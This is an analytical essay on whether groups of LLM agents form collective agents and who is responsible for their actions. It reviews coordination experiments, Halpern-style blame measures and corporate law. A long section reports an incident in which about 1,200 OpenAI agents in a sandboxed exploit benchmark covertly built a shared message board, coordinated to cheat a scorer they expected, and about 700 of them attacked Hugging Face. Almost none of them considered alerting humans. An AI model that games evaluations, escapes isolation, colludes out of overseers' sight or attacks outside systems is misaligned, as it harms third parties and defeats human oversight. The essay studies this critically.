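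The experiment therefore tests coordination. Because the prompts were assigned at random, the results show that prompts change how a group coordinates, but no one intervened during a game to see whether the group would still pursue the target. An experimenter could, for example, secretly fix one agent's guess at 20 and see whether the other nine compensate. Even if they did, the group's goal would be the one in every member's instructions, and simple feedback might be enough to produce the compensation, as it is when a thermostat compensates for an open window.

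Three of the four other models that Riedl tried gave similar results. The smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly failed to stop oscillating. Agents running Qwen3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, sometimes got stuck reasoning endlessly about the other agents.

### How strongly agents respond to each other

Agents that run on the same model may agree because they influence each other or because the shared model gives them similar opinions. Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, separates these explanations by telling an agent a neighbour's opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, varying that number and recording how far the agent's own opinion moves. The agent's movement per point of change in the neighbour's opinion, which Yang calls the coupling gain, is 0 for an agent that ignores its neighbour and 1 for one that adopts the neighbour's view completely. DeepSeek's model had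 the highest gain of the five models tested, 0.43, so its opinion moved about 17 points when the neighbour's moved 40. Claude had the lowest, 0.15, and moved 6 points.

This is an intervention, so a shared way of thinking can't explain the result. But the influence was hardly social, because the gains were about the same when the number came from no one in particular. DeepSeek's gain was then 0.50, compared with 0.47 when the number came from a neighbour in the same test, and Claude's was 0.09, compared with 0.11.

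Yang first measured how far each model moved towards a group that disagreed with it in writing, then let groups of six agents discuss a question in writing.

| Model | Gain from one neighbour's number | Pull of a group's written views | Final spread of opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.43 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 |
| Qwen | 0.28 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 |
| Gemini | 0.25 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 |
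| GPT-5.5 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 4.6 |
| Claude | 0.15 | 0.22 | 3.0 |

The two models that yielded least to one neighbour were the only ones whose groups reached agreement. The change from numbers to text does not fully explain this, because DeepSeek still had a gain of 0.27 when a single neighbour gave a written argument. Yang proves that in the standard mathematical models of opinion, where the influences of several neighbours are added or averaged, an agent that yields to one neighbour must also yield to several who agree. DeepSeek does not fit this pattern, although the reversal was only suggestive across a larger set of 15 models (p = 0.07). The pull of a group predicted agreement better. Across 16 models, a stronger pull went with a smaller final spread (correlation −0.70).

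Agents can also agree without influencing each other. Yang gave groups of agents different average starting estimates of the percentage of the Earth's surface that is water. Groups running Qwen ended near the true value, 71%, whether they started at 15% or 90%. Groups running DeepSeek ended close to where they started. The Qwen agents presumably agreed because each already knew the answer.

An outsider could predict a Qwen group's answer perfectly by treating it either as one agent that knows some geography or as six agents who never speak. The causal criterion does not distinguish these cases. Suppose two agents take separate exams, and each tries to get its own answers right. A single agent that took both exams and wanted the highest combined mark would give the same answers, and would change them in the same way if the questions changed. Leaving ties aside, the two agents therefore meet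 the criterion for a collective agent, although neither affects the other. An experimenter who wants to show that interaction has made a group into an agent should also test the same members without letting them interact.

Yang's experiments measure influence, and they change both the messages one agent receives and the starting position of a whole group. The groups had only six to ten members, and each kind of experiment was run only a few times. The agents only stated opinions, and nothing depended on their conclusions, so the results give no evidence about group goals.

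### Predicting a crowd from its members

If influence depends on the setting, a researcher who wants to predict a group's behavior from its members has to test those members in the right setting. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) shows how much this matters, using simulated social networks of 1,000 agents that all run Mistral 7B, a small open model. Each agent sees a political post and how many of its contacts support the post, then decides whether to share it. A few agents share the post at the start, and the others decide again each time another of their contacts shares it.

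Baumann and Starnini queried agents individually, 200 times for each combination of contacts and sharers, which took about two million queries per post. They then replaced the agents with random draws that used the measured sharing probabilities. If an agent shares with probability 0.2 after one contact has shared and 0.5 after a second, the chance that it has shared by then is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Applying the same rule to every agent gives the size of the cascade.

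The predictions closely matched the full simulations, including most of the points at which a post suddenly spread to the whole network. They failed when the researchers ignored how many contacts an agent had. An agent almost never shared a post when 2 of its 10 contacts had shared it, but when the same fraction had shared it among 100 contacts, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post.

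A post supporting gun ownership shows how an average can hide a tipping point. Agents with three contacts shared the post with probability 0.82 when one of those contacts had shared it. Averaged over agents with different numbers of contacts, the probability was 0.45 when a third of their contacts had shared it. On a sparse network, where most agents have few contacts, the post could spread from under 2 percent of the agents to 73 percent, which the prediction from the average missed completely.

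The agents had no memory, and each decision depended only on the post and two numbers, so the measurements captured everything that could affect a decision. This makes the success of the detailed prediction less surprising. Baumann and Starnini note that real agents also have memories and personas and can see who shared a post. Their experiment used one model and one prompt.

The study is a good example of explaining a group's behavior through its members. A table of individual probabilities accounts for a sudden cascade that can look like a crowd making up its mind. This explanation does not rule out a group agent, because the causal criterion allows agents at both levels, but nothing in the experiment suggests one. The researchers measured influence by changing what agents saw and how many began by sharing. Each agent could only share a post or not, so the crowd had no other route to try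 if someone blocked the spread.

### A society that rarely answers

In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ability in a much larger population, the more than two million members of MoltBook, a social network for AI agents. Using accounts that resembled those of ordinary agents, they posted 2,158 very hard exam questions and waited for comments. At least one comment contained the right answer for 0.19 percent of the questions. Two models that commonly power the agents on the site did far better alone. GPT-5.2 answered 7.0 percent correctly, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7 percent.

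Most of this gap arises because 98.4 percent of the questions received no comments. On the 35 questions that did, the discussion as a whole reached the right answer 3 times, while GPT-5.2 was right 5 times and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 7 times. This sample is too small to show much about how well the agents reason together. When Li and colleagues gave the discussions to nine models as background reading, with explicit answers removed, three models improved, one stayed the same and five got worse.

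Most posts that set easier tasks also got no reply. In one task, Li and colleagues posted a school arithmetic problem and had other accounts supply the necessary facts in separate comments. Of 103 such posts, 93 got no outside reply, but 11 of the 12 attempts to solve a problem were correct. In another task, an agent only had to continue a count. Nobody replied to 35 of the 50 posts, and only 6 of the 17 replies to the rest gave the correct next number.

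Li and colleagues conclude that collective intelligence does not emerge from scale alone. Their results are weaker evidence about collective agency, because the agents had no particular reason to answer. A company may likewise ignore a stranger's exam questions and still be pursuing profit. Adding posts to the site was an intervention, but it did not obstruct anything the population might have been trying to achieve.

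Threads on MoltBook rarely went beyond a single round of replies, which is evidence against the idea that the whole site acts as one agent through conversation. Some of its agents may still act together because they have the same owner. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could confirm only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million MoltBook agents. The accounts of one owner would be a better candidate for a causal test than the whole site.

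### Do shared conventions make a population an agent?

In their framework for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues cite Riedl's experiment and an earlier one on conventions as studies of collective agency in populations of language models. They write that the agents in Riedl's groups formed goal-directed units with roles that nobody had assigned. Riedl did not tell any agent to guess high or low, but did give all of them the goal and each a different persona.

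The other experiment, reported in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), put 24 agents in random pairs. Each agent picked one of ten letters as a "name", gained points if its partner picked the same one and lost points otherwise. Each agent could remember its last five encounters. The prompt did not mention the wider population.

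Ashery and colleagues tested four models, and with each one the whole population of agents eventually settled on the same letter. With three of the models, this happened within about 15 rounds. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement. Some letters won much more often than others, even where agents had shown no preference in their first choice. The researchers call this a collective bias that can emerge without individual bias.

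However, individual agents did show the bias once their memories were no longer empty. In one test with the letters M and Q, agents with a particular history of two failed matches chose M 84.8 percent of the time, but when the letters in that history were swapped, they chose Q only 45.1 percent of the time. Testing agents with empty memories could not reveal this, so, as in the network study, the researchers had to test the members in the situations that the group would put them in.

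A convention can also form without being anyone's goal. Each agent tried to match its current partner, and agreement across the population was a side effect. The population resembles the two agents choosing a file format, who can get stuck on the worse one. Ashery and colleagues made all the letters equally valuable, so their experiment could not show whether a population would move together to a better convention.

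In another change that bears on the causal criterion, the researchers waited until a population had settled on a name, then added agents that always used a different one. The whole population switched to the new name if there were enough of these committed agents, and otherwise settled into a mixture of the two.

A single agent that wanted as many matches as possible would behave differently. Suppose 2 of 24 agents are committed to the new name. If the other 22 keep the old one, 232 of the 276 possible pairs match, or 84 percent. If they all switch, every pair matches. A single agent that controlled the 22 and knew about the other two would therefore switch them all immediately, however few committed agents there were. An ordinary member has little reason to switch, because only 2 of its 23 possible partners use the new name. The mixed populations are evidence against treating the group as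 one agent that seeks agreement.

The claim in the Australian framework therefore has little support if collective agency means pursuing a goal as a group. The framework's definition also includes new capabilities, and a population's ability to settle on a common name may be one. But a group can have a new capability without being an agent, as when a traffic jam delays an ambulance. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026), a manifesto on the safety of interacting AI agents, cites the same experiment only for what it measured, shared conventions and collective bias.

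### From strategies to a direct test

An experiment on conflicts of interest comes closer to testing for group goals. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three language models to describe strategies for repeated games and then turn them into code. In half the prompts they asked for a strategy that served the group, and in the other half for a selfish one. Because the strategies were programs, the researchers could run each one against all 5,461 histories that its opponents could produce in a short four-player game, and build groups of up to 256 players.

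In one game, each player either keeps 1 point or contributes it. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all the players. With four players, someone who contributes 1 point gets back only 0.5, but the group as a whole gets 2. Everyone ends up with 2 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. Willis and colleagues simulated users who copied whichever model and attitude had earned others more points. In larger groups, most users ended up with selfish strategies that earned little. A single agent trying to maximize the total would have contributed every time, so it would be a poor model of these populations.

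The same game could test the causal criterion directly. Suppose the game multiplies contributions by k instead of doubling them. A single agent that wants the highest total contributes whenever k is above 1, while four selfish players in a single round contribute only when k is above 4. An experimenter could vary k between 1 and 4, where the two predictions differ. The models should be asked for new strategies each time, since programs written for one value of k may not respond to another.

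Contributions in this range would not settle whether the players form a single agent, because in a repeated game even selfish players may contribute to keep the others contributing. The experimenter could then replace one player with a program that never contributes and tell the other three. With k at 2, a single agent controlling those three would still contribute every time, because each contribution takes 1 point from the contributor and returns 1.5 points to the three combined. Players who contribute only while everyone else does would stop.

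## A case record: the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

Nobody seems to have run such a test on a group of hundreds of AI agents, but one large group left an unusually detailed record. From 7 July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must use a specific software flaw to retrieve a secret string. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for each other on a shared internal service. By 13 July they had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

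The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research. It traces the motive to exercises that were impossible to beat in the intended way, because agents stuck on them went looking for ways to cheat. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its targets are impossible in this sense.

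Within hours, agents on the board could work out the correct string for any task. Most did not simply submit it, because they had read the paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would fail any agent that got its answer by forbidden means. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym had no such check, so the string alone would have passed, but the agents spent days trying to fool the check they expected. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

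### How the agents organised themselves

The main board began when an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 asked for help with an impossible task. About ten hours later, it passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget, so the newer agent could run for longer. This successor sent out hundreds of assignments. According to METR, it sent about 10 percent of all assignments while it was active, and 9 agents in a random sample of 30 had at some point received work that traced back to it. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) calls it "the new boss", which seems to overstate its role. The main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face were other agents, which took on that role on 11 July and divided the attackers into "lanes".

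The agents also developed rules for sharing work. A file could have an "owner", and an agent could post HOLD or VETO to stop others from acting. In one team, a file that everybody needed disappeared while its owner was not responding. A teammate looked up how long the group had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later came back and thanked the teammate. The rules worked less well in another case, where an agent gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and went ahead when none replied in time.

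### Volunteers and dissenters

Some agents risked their own runs to help the others. They tried experiments that might reveal something about the scorer but were likely to make them fail their own tasks, and several crashed or broke their runs this way. "Recruiters" looked for agents that had little budget left, or that had already seen the secret string and so believed the scorer would fail them anyway. One agent with a very large budget hesitated, then agreed under pressure, reasoning that its prospects were "maybe already near zero".

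This fits a single agent, but it also fits other explanations. Suppose an experiment would end the volunteer's run and raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. The others would gain 3 passes on average and the volunteer would lose at most one, so a single agent that wanted as many passes as possible would go ahead even if the volunteer had been certain to pass. It would still choose the volunteer with the least to lose. An agent that cared mostly about its own task and slightly about its peers would volunteer only if its own chances were poor. Both explanations therefore predict that most volunteers had little to lose.

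Agents with more to lose are therefore more informative. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment prepared its own version, then deleted it minutes before submitting its answer. It had decided that the experiment would add too little to justify the risk to its own task, and in its recorded reasoning it seems to have weighed only its own chances.

Outright refusals were rare. METR describes one agent that recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using access it knew was illegitimate but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. When an agent asked permission to email the owner of a private dataset, a second agent vetoed the plan as social engineering, and the first obeyed. A search of all the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which one tried to.

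### What the investigators could see

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had the contents of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. To check how complete the transcripts were, they drew 100 messages from the board at random and traced 93 to the exact action that produced them. They estimate that the transcripts cover slightly over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

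The investigators could not read so much text in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 percent of the agents under investigation. METR warns that this model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. Two of the model's searches covered team structures and large joint projects, the topics that matter most for collective agency, but the investigators did not have time to use much of the results.

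The figures on motive also rely on the model's labels, which the investigators did not check in detail. For 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, the model labelled every reason it found. It recorded an interest in the scorer for 97 agents, a search for solutions or other agents' work for 89, an assignment from another agent for 25, and a wish to help peers or the collective for 21.

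OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation, which excluded how training had produced the behaviour. It could remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that nothing important to the conclusions was removed except where identified in the report. The investigators could not run the main model themselves because OpenAI had deactivated it.

In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport points out that a model's written reasoning may be a plausible story rather than what led to its action. This makes a remark such as "We should obey collective" weak evidence of a common will, but it doesn't affect the record of who sent what to whom and what they did next. Newport had also described the swarm as a few programs that split up their own work, but he corrected this after reading METR's report, which implied many hundreds of independent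 programs.

### Copies of one model

About 95 percent of the agents were copies of a single experimental model, and copies can behave alike without coordinating. For example, agents in these runs founded two message boards about five hours apart, and the founder of the larger one did not know about the other. On 9 July, an agent set up a personal mailbox, which nobody used. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox.

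Common training may also explain why the agents were so willing to help each other. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. Anderson says in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI believes training models to work under another agent's direction played an important part in their deference. Strangers with cooperative habits can work well together without becoming a single agent.

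The agents divided up the work, answered each other's questions and built on each other's discoveries. Shared weights alone can't explain this, because copies that merely behaved alike would have duplicated each other's work. Being copies may have made working together easier, though. METR often saw agents understand messages that seemed too short to make sense on their own, perhaps because sender and reader were the same model working on similar tasks.

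The agents coordinated, but it is harder to tell how much of their agreement came from influence on one another. On 11 July, the share of agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent after one of them confirmed a breakthrough. They may have joined because the group had changed its plan. Or each may have read the announcement and joined for the sake of its own task, just as Searle's picnickers all run to the shelter because each of them feels the rain.

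A comparison with similar agents that never saw the board would help, but METR's data cover only agents that used it. Even the other agents in the same runs would be a poor comparison because, as Anderson points out, agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. That may also be why so few objected.

### One agent, several or many?

The best evidence that the group was one agent is that the work continued towards the same end while its members changed. Coordinators handed over their notes, new arrivals joined existing projects, and hundreds of agents moved to a more promising route when one appeared. METR did not notice agents leaving the common work to others to concentrate on their own tasks. The group also reached some intermediate goals that a lone agent probably could not have, although it never found a general way to fool the scorer. METR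 can't say how much the coordination helped and how much it distracted the agents.

The group's aims changed several times. In the first hours, most messages were about legitimate solutions, by 10 July most were about the scorer, and a day later most were about Hugging Face. These changes are compatible with a single agent, which can change its methods while keeping its goal. But agents also wanted different things from the same attack, which is harder to reconcile with the group being one agent. PHASEONE10841's successor hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the exercises, and seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection. Many others had no clear idea how the attack would help them.

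Each agent also had its own task and its own score. A general way to fool the scorer would have helped all of them, so they had a reason to work together whether or not they shared a final goal. Similarly, neighbours snowed in on the same road may dig it out together efficiently, and an onlooker could predict their digging by treating them as one agent. The onlooker could tell whether they share a final goal only once a snowplough reaches some of the houses, by seeing whether those neighbours keep digging or drive to work.

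The best candidates for collective agents are probably small teams, such as the one that replaced its missing file. That team had a definite membership and a common project, and it made up for the loss of a member, as a team of agents repairing a program would if one of them took over from a missing tester. But this is one episode, picked from a vast record because it was interesting. For the group of 1,200, the record fits many agents with a common obstacle at least as well as it fits one agent. Anderson mentions that contact with the swarm may have made each agent behave worse, or that the swarm may itself have been an agent with worse aims than its members. The causal criterion allows both to be true.

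### The Board as a higher-level entity

*The Hermon Moment* proposes a category between a crowd and an agent. It distinguishes the message board, a place to store text, from "the Board", a social entity that the agents created by using it. Nobody designed the Board, its projects and conventions outlasted individual agents, its members had different roles, and agents treated its demands as reasons to act. When one agent tried to put off a risky experiment it had promised to take part in, another urged it to keep its promise, and it decided to do so. The paper calls this self-transcendence, because rules that the agents had made together now constrained them from above.

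The title refers to an ancient Jewish story in which two hundred angels bind themselves by an oath on Mount Hermon. The paper argues that people will tend to retell the incident the same way, as if many agents had become one at a single moment, although the logs contain no such moment. Axios's line "They built an organization" is an early example.

The paper concedes that the Board is not a corporate agent, since its membership kept changing and it had no unified way of making decisions. It compares the Board to queues and markets, which also constrain the people who create them. But a queue can constrain everyone in it without having a goal. The paper also holds that a description of the Board can't replace the detailed record of what the agents did, whereas the causal criterion requires a simple model that can replace the detailed one. The paper's account of the Board could therefore be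 correct even if the Board is not a collective agent.

It is also unclear whether the authority belonged to the Board or to particular agents. On 13 July, an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted reaction. Agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, and by the end of the day 19 of them had sent 429 signed messages. METR believes they did this partly to prove who had sent a HOLD or a VETO. If the sender's identity mattered that much, at least some of the authority belonged to particular agents.

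### Changes that would separate the readings

An experimenter could learn more by changing the group's circumstances. The table lists three such changes, the result expected under each reading, and the closest event in the record.

| Change | One agent | Many separate agents | Closest event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove only the coordinators | Others take over and the projects continue | Joint projects stall and agents return to their own tasks | On 12 July, the eleven leading coordinators of the attack had all stopped, along with many other agents |
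| Close the board | Members find each other again and resume the same projects | Agents work alone, or start new projects with whoever they find | On 6 July, OpenAI erased an earlier board |
| Tell half the agents that any correct answer will pass | They stay to help the other half | They submit their answers and leave | None |

The events of 12 July are poor evidence of what removing the coordinators would have done. Activity fell sharply, but so did the number of agents, and the attack had produced little of use for fooling the scorer. METR suspects that an outside process ended the runs but does not know which one. By the next day, a new coordinator had emerged and the remaining agents had turned back to OpenAI's own systems. This could be the same collective agent trying another route, or a smaller group starting something new. Hugging Face locked the agents out on the same day, and some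 of those that noticed decided to wait.

The erased board is even weaker evidence. The agents that METR studied started after OpenAI had erased the old messages, so they could not pick up an old project from them. Anderson treats the return of a board as a sign that the swarms that survive such events will tend to be the more persistent ones, but these agents' new boards are better evidence that copies of the same model tend to have the same idea than that one group survived.

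The agents' false belief about the scorer can partly stand in for a change in what the scorer rewards. A reader who commented on Newport's essay suggests that agents without this belief would not have done much of what they did. This sensible prediction supports treating the agents as pursuing a pass. But it does not show whether they were 1,200 separate agents or had a single agent in charge of them all, because in both cases they would submit the string once they knew it was enough. Telling only half of them would be a better test, as with the snowplough. Even then, agents with cooperative habits might stay to help, so the experimenter should also check whether they divide the remaining work as a single agent would.

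The main model has been deactivated, so these experiments would need a different model, but investigators could still make a rougher comparison using the existing transcripts. They could find every agent that was asked to risk its own run, estimate its chances of passing from its remaining budget and whether it had seen the string, and count how many agreed. If agents with good chances agreed whenever the expected benefit to the group exceeded their own loss, that would be much stronger evidence that the group was one agent than a few striking quotations are.

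## Who answers for what a group of AI agents does

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) measures how responsible each agent is when many agents together cause a harm. For each agent, it counts the number k of other things that would have had to change before the outcome depended on that agent alone. The agent's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), or 0 if the agent did not help to cause the outcome.

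Suppose a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. No single vote made a difference, but if five voters had switched sides, the result would have been 6–5 and each remaining vote would have been decisive. Each voter therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the candidate had won 6–5 in the first place, each of the six winning voters would have a degree of 1. (Chockler and Halpern use an older version of Halpern's definition of causation than the one described earlier, so every vote in a unanimous decision counts as a cause.)

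In a large group, each agent's degree of responsibility can be very small. Suppose 700 agents attack a company and any 10 of them could have done it. The attack would depend on one particular agent only if 690 others had stayed out, so each agent's degree of responsibility is 1/691. Chockler and Halpern suggest using the same measure to check whether a system can survive faults, because the system can do without a component that has a low degree of responsibility. The attack is hard to prevent for the same reason, since an operator would have had to stop 691 of the 700 agents.

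The degrees also don't add up to 1. The six winning voters' degrees in the 6–5 election total 6, so a court could not use them to divide damages.

Chockler and Halpern define blame as the degree of responsibility that an agent should have expected before acting, given its beliefs. Suppose that one rifle in a firing squad of ten has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman who fires the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. A doctor who has no idea that a drug is dangerous gets no blame for the patient's death based on what he believed, but he may get a great deal based on what he should have known, which is the standard courts often use. There is no settled view yet of what a language-model agent should have known.

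### Blame for a group that could have coordinated

Each member of a group can have almost no blame even when the group is plainly at fault. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen who share a lake. If at least 10 of them overfish, the fish will die out. Each expects at least 10 others to overfish whatever he does, so they all overfish and the fish die out. Each fisherman has almost no blame because he didn't think he could change the outcome.

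Friedenberg and Halpern therefore ask what the fishermen could have done together, and what it would have cost them to organise it. A group's degree of blame is

δ × (N − extra cost) / N,

where δ is how much the best available plan would have lowered the probability of the harm, and N determines how heavily costs count. If the fishermen could cheaply have agreed on fines for overfishing, they have a lot of blame. If no two of them speak the same language, they have very little.

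Another example is a committee of seven that needs four votes to pass a bill. Five members vote no and the bill fails. One of the five believed that each of the other six would vote yes with probability 0.6, which gave the bill a 54 percent chance without her vote. She also believed that if all seven members applied social pressure, at a total cost of 700, each of these probabilities would rise to 0.95. The bill would then almost certainly pass, and its probability of failure would be 0.453 lower. The paper's figures imply an N of about 5,000, so the group's blame is 0.453 × (5,000 − 700) / 5,000, or 0.39.

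Friedenberg and Halpern divide the group's blame among its members using the Shapley value from game theory. If the members join the group one at a time, each newcomer adds some amount to the group's blame. A member's share is the average of that amount over every possible order of joining. This is the only method in which the shares add up to the whole group's blame, members' names don't affect their shares, and contributing more never reduces a member's share.

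The woman who voted no gets 0.073 of the group's total blame of 0.39. If she had thought social pressure less effective, the group's blame would have been lower (0.317) but hers slightly higher (0.079), because her own vote matters more when the group has no good alternative.

Some philosophers doubt that one can always divide blame this way. David Cooper compared a group to a stew whose flavour comes from the combination of ingredients, so no ingredient has a share of it. Friedenberg and Halpern acknowledge that Cooper would reject the requirement that the members' shares add up to the total.

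### Harm that no member could have prevented

Suppose one AI agent saves a customer list in a shared folder, as its instructions allow. A second agent publishes everything in that folder online, as its own instructions allow. Neither agent knows about the other, and neither considers it possible that the list will be published, so on Chockler and Halpern's definition neither has any blame. The two have no way to coordinate, so on Friedenberg and Halpern's definition their blame as a group is also zero.

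That may be a fair judgment of the two agents, but it leaves out the engineer who set up the folder. Under Friedenberg and Halpern's definition, adding a person to a group can never lower the group's blame, because the larger group could do anything the smaller one could. If the engineer could easily have separated the two agents, the enlarged group has a lot of blame, and the Shapley value assigns all of it to her. An analyst who considers only the AI agents can therefore find a gap in responsibility only because the analysis leaves out someone who is to blame.

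The engineer may not have foreseen the problem either. Friedenberg and Halpern find it unclear what a group's beliefs would be when judging blame, and allow the analyst to use society's view of what a reasonable person would have believed. If even a reasonable engineer would have missed the danger, nobody is to blame. Somebody still has to bear the cost, but the law can decide who pays without finding blame, as it does when it holds manufacturers liable for defective products whether or not they were careless.

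A lack of records often makes it hard to assign responsibility. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) argues that when components cause harm even though each followed its rules, nobody can compute responsibility unless the system keeps a verified record of what each one contributed. It also argues that these records should be available while the system is running, so that people can intervene. But *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a chain of responsibility through many AI agents may have no unique end, and compares the difficulty to finding who is at fault within a corporation. Evidence that somebody ran an agent under negligent policies could still change how blame is divided.

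### Holding the group itself responsible

If no way of dividing responsibility among the members is satisfactory, one might hold the group responsible as a whole. List and Pettit think this makes sense for some groups, but only if they meet conditions beyond those for agency. The group must face a choice that matters morally, be able to understand the options and judge them as right or wrong, and have enough control to choose between them. A two-year-old who lets go of a pram on a hill is an agent with control over the pram, but she doesn't understand what she has done.

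The case of the employees who voted on a safety device shows why List and Pettit want to hold groups responsible. The employees' procedure produced a plan they all opposed. If a similar procedure produced a harmful plan, each member could truthfully say they had not wanted it. A company that had to answer for the result would have a reason to change the procedure.

In 2021, List extended this reasoning from companies to AI systems, which are also agents without human bodies. He proposed that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents or someone else has agreed to accept liability.

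People often regard free will as a precondition for responsibility. In his later paper on free will, List argues that having it requires all three of intentional agency, alternative courses of action, and causal control, meaning that the agent's beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does. A sleepwalker who knocks over a lamp causes the damage but fails these conditions. On List's account, determinism does not rule out free will, so frozen weights would not excuse a language model from responsibility.

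A causal test of group agency can provide evidence about goals and control, but not about moral understanding. A group of pricing programs might respond to every change in costs and demand exactly as a single profit-seeking firm would, and keep prices high together, without representing anything as wrong. According to the record of the Hugging Face attack, however, one agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out, and another vetoed an email it judged to be social engineering. These agents could apparently, at least sometimes, apply moral or legal categories to what they were doing.

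The agents' judgments don't automatically belong to the group. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* reports Virginia Held's view that a collective with a decision procedure can be morally responsible, but a random collection of people cannot. The message board had rules for holding or vetoing an action, but no procedure that settled what all 1,200 agents would do. A small team that obeyed its members' vetoes would be a better candidate for moral responsibility than the whole population.

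### Does blaming the group excuse its owners?

The philosopher H. D. Lewis argued shortly after the Second World War that only individuals act and are responsible for what they do. His worry about collective guilt applies at least as well to AI, since a developer with an unsafe product would benefit if an independent group of agents were blamed instead.

The Shapley value makes this worry precise. Suppose a developer could easily have stopped an attack alone. The developer's three agents could have stopped it only if all three had refused, since any one of them could carry it out. Across all the orders in which the four could join, the developer adds the full amount of blame unless all three agents come first, which happens in one order in four. The developer's share is therefore 3/4, and each agent's share is 1/12.

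If an investigator decides that the three agents are really one collective agent, there are only two parties. Each could have stopped the attack, so each gets a share of 1/2. The developer's share has fallen by a third, although nobody did anything differently. With 700 agents, it would fall from 700/701 to 1/2.

This is a good reason not to let the number of agents determine how much a human owes, but it doesn't show that group responsibility is a mistake. If a court decides what the developer should have done and how much harm resulted from not doing it, its answer need not depend on whether the agents were one or many. The developer and the group can both be answerable for the same harm, as a company and its employee can.

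Ordinary people may also be less inclined to excuse humans than the worry suggests. In experiments described in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), when a human and an AI both intended the harm they caused, participants assigned more causal responsibility to the human, even when the human was further from the outcome in the chain of events. When both parties were components of one AI system, participants assigned more to the component nearer the outcome. If investigators judge AI systems the same way, they will tend to focus on the agent that carried out an attack and overlook the one that planned it.

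### How the law treats companies

Courts have long had to decide which human actions count as a company's. In the United States, a company is generally liable for harm an employee causes in the course of the job. It is not liable for the acts of an employee who is pursuing purely private aims, though it may still be liable for its own carelessness in hiring or supervising that person. Courts can sometimes hold a company responsible even if nobody can identify which employee was at fault.

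Crimes that require a guilty mind are harder to attribute to a group. In 1987, the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An official inquiry found carelessness at every level of the company. The company was prosecuted for manslaughter, but the case failed because English law then required that someone senior enough to count as the company's mind be personally guilty. Parliament later passed a law under which a company's guilt depends instead on how it managed its activities.

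Courts also have to decide what a company knows. They usually treat what an employee learns on the job as the company's knowledge. In a case against the Bank of New England, decided on appeal in the same year as the ferry disaster, a US court went further and allowed the jury to add together what different employees knew. A customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than 10,000 dollars in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had not reported it. The bank could therefore count as knowing something that no employee knew, much as a group that votes on premises can reach a conclusion that no member holds.

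All these rules begin with people. A clerk's knowledge can count as the bank's because the clerk has a recognised position there. An AI agent has no legal standing as an employee, and courts have generally treated software as a tool of whoever uses it. That approach works well when the user wanted the harm or was careless, but badly when a crime requires intent and only the software had anything resembling it. Combining what a company's employees know doesn't help if the relevant facts exist only in messages between agents that no employee has read.

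### Thin and thick identity

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the first legal question is which AI acted. They imagine a man in 2030 who lets an AI assistant improve his home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a cluster of cheap open-source agents. Three months later, the FBI arrives because his network has been using a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, the other systems deny fault, and the logs show an approval from an assistant copy that nobody claims as theirs.

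To deal with such cases, Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. Thin identity connects each action by an AI to a human who can answer for it, much as banks must know who their customers are. Thick identity identifies the AI agents themselves by finding units with stable, coherent goals.

Arbel and colleagues think thin identity is not enough because owners cannot foresee or supervise everything their agents do. If a shop worker attacks a customer for private reasons, the law punishes the worker, who was in the best position to prevent it. Arbel and colleagues want the law to be able to punish an AI agent in a similar way, by taking away money or computing power that it needs for its goals. They claim only that AI agents' behaviour responds to such losses, not that the agents feel anything.

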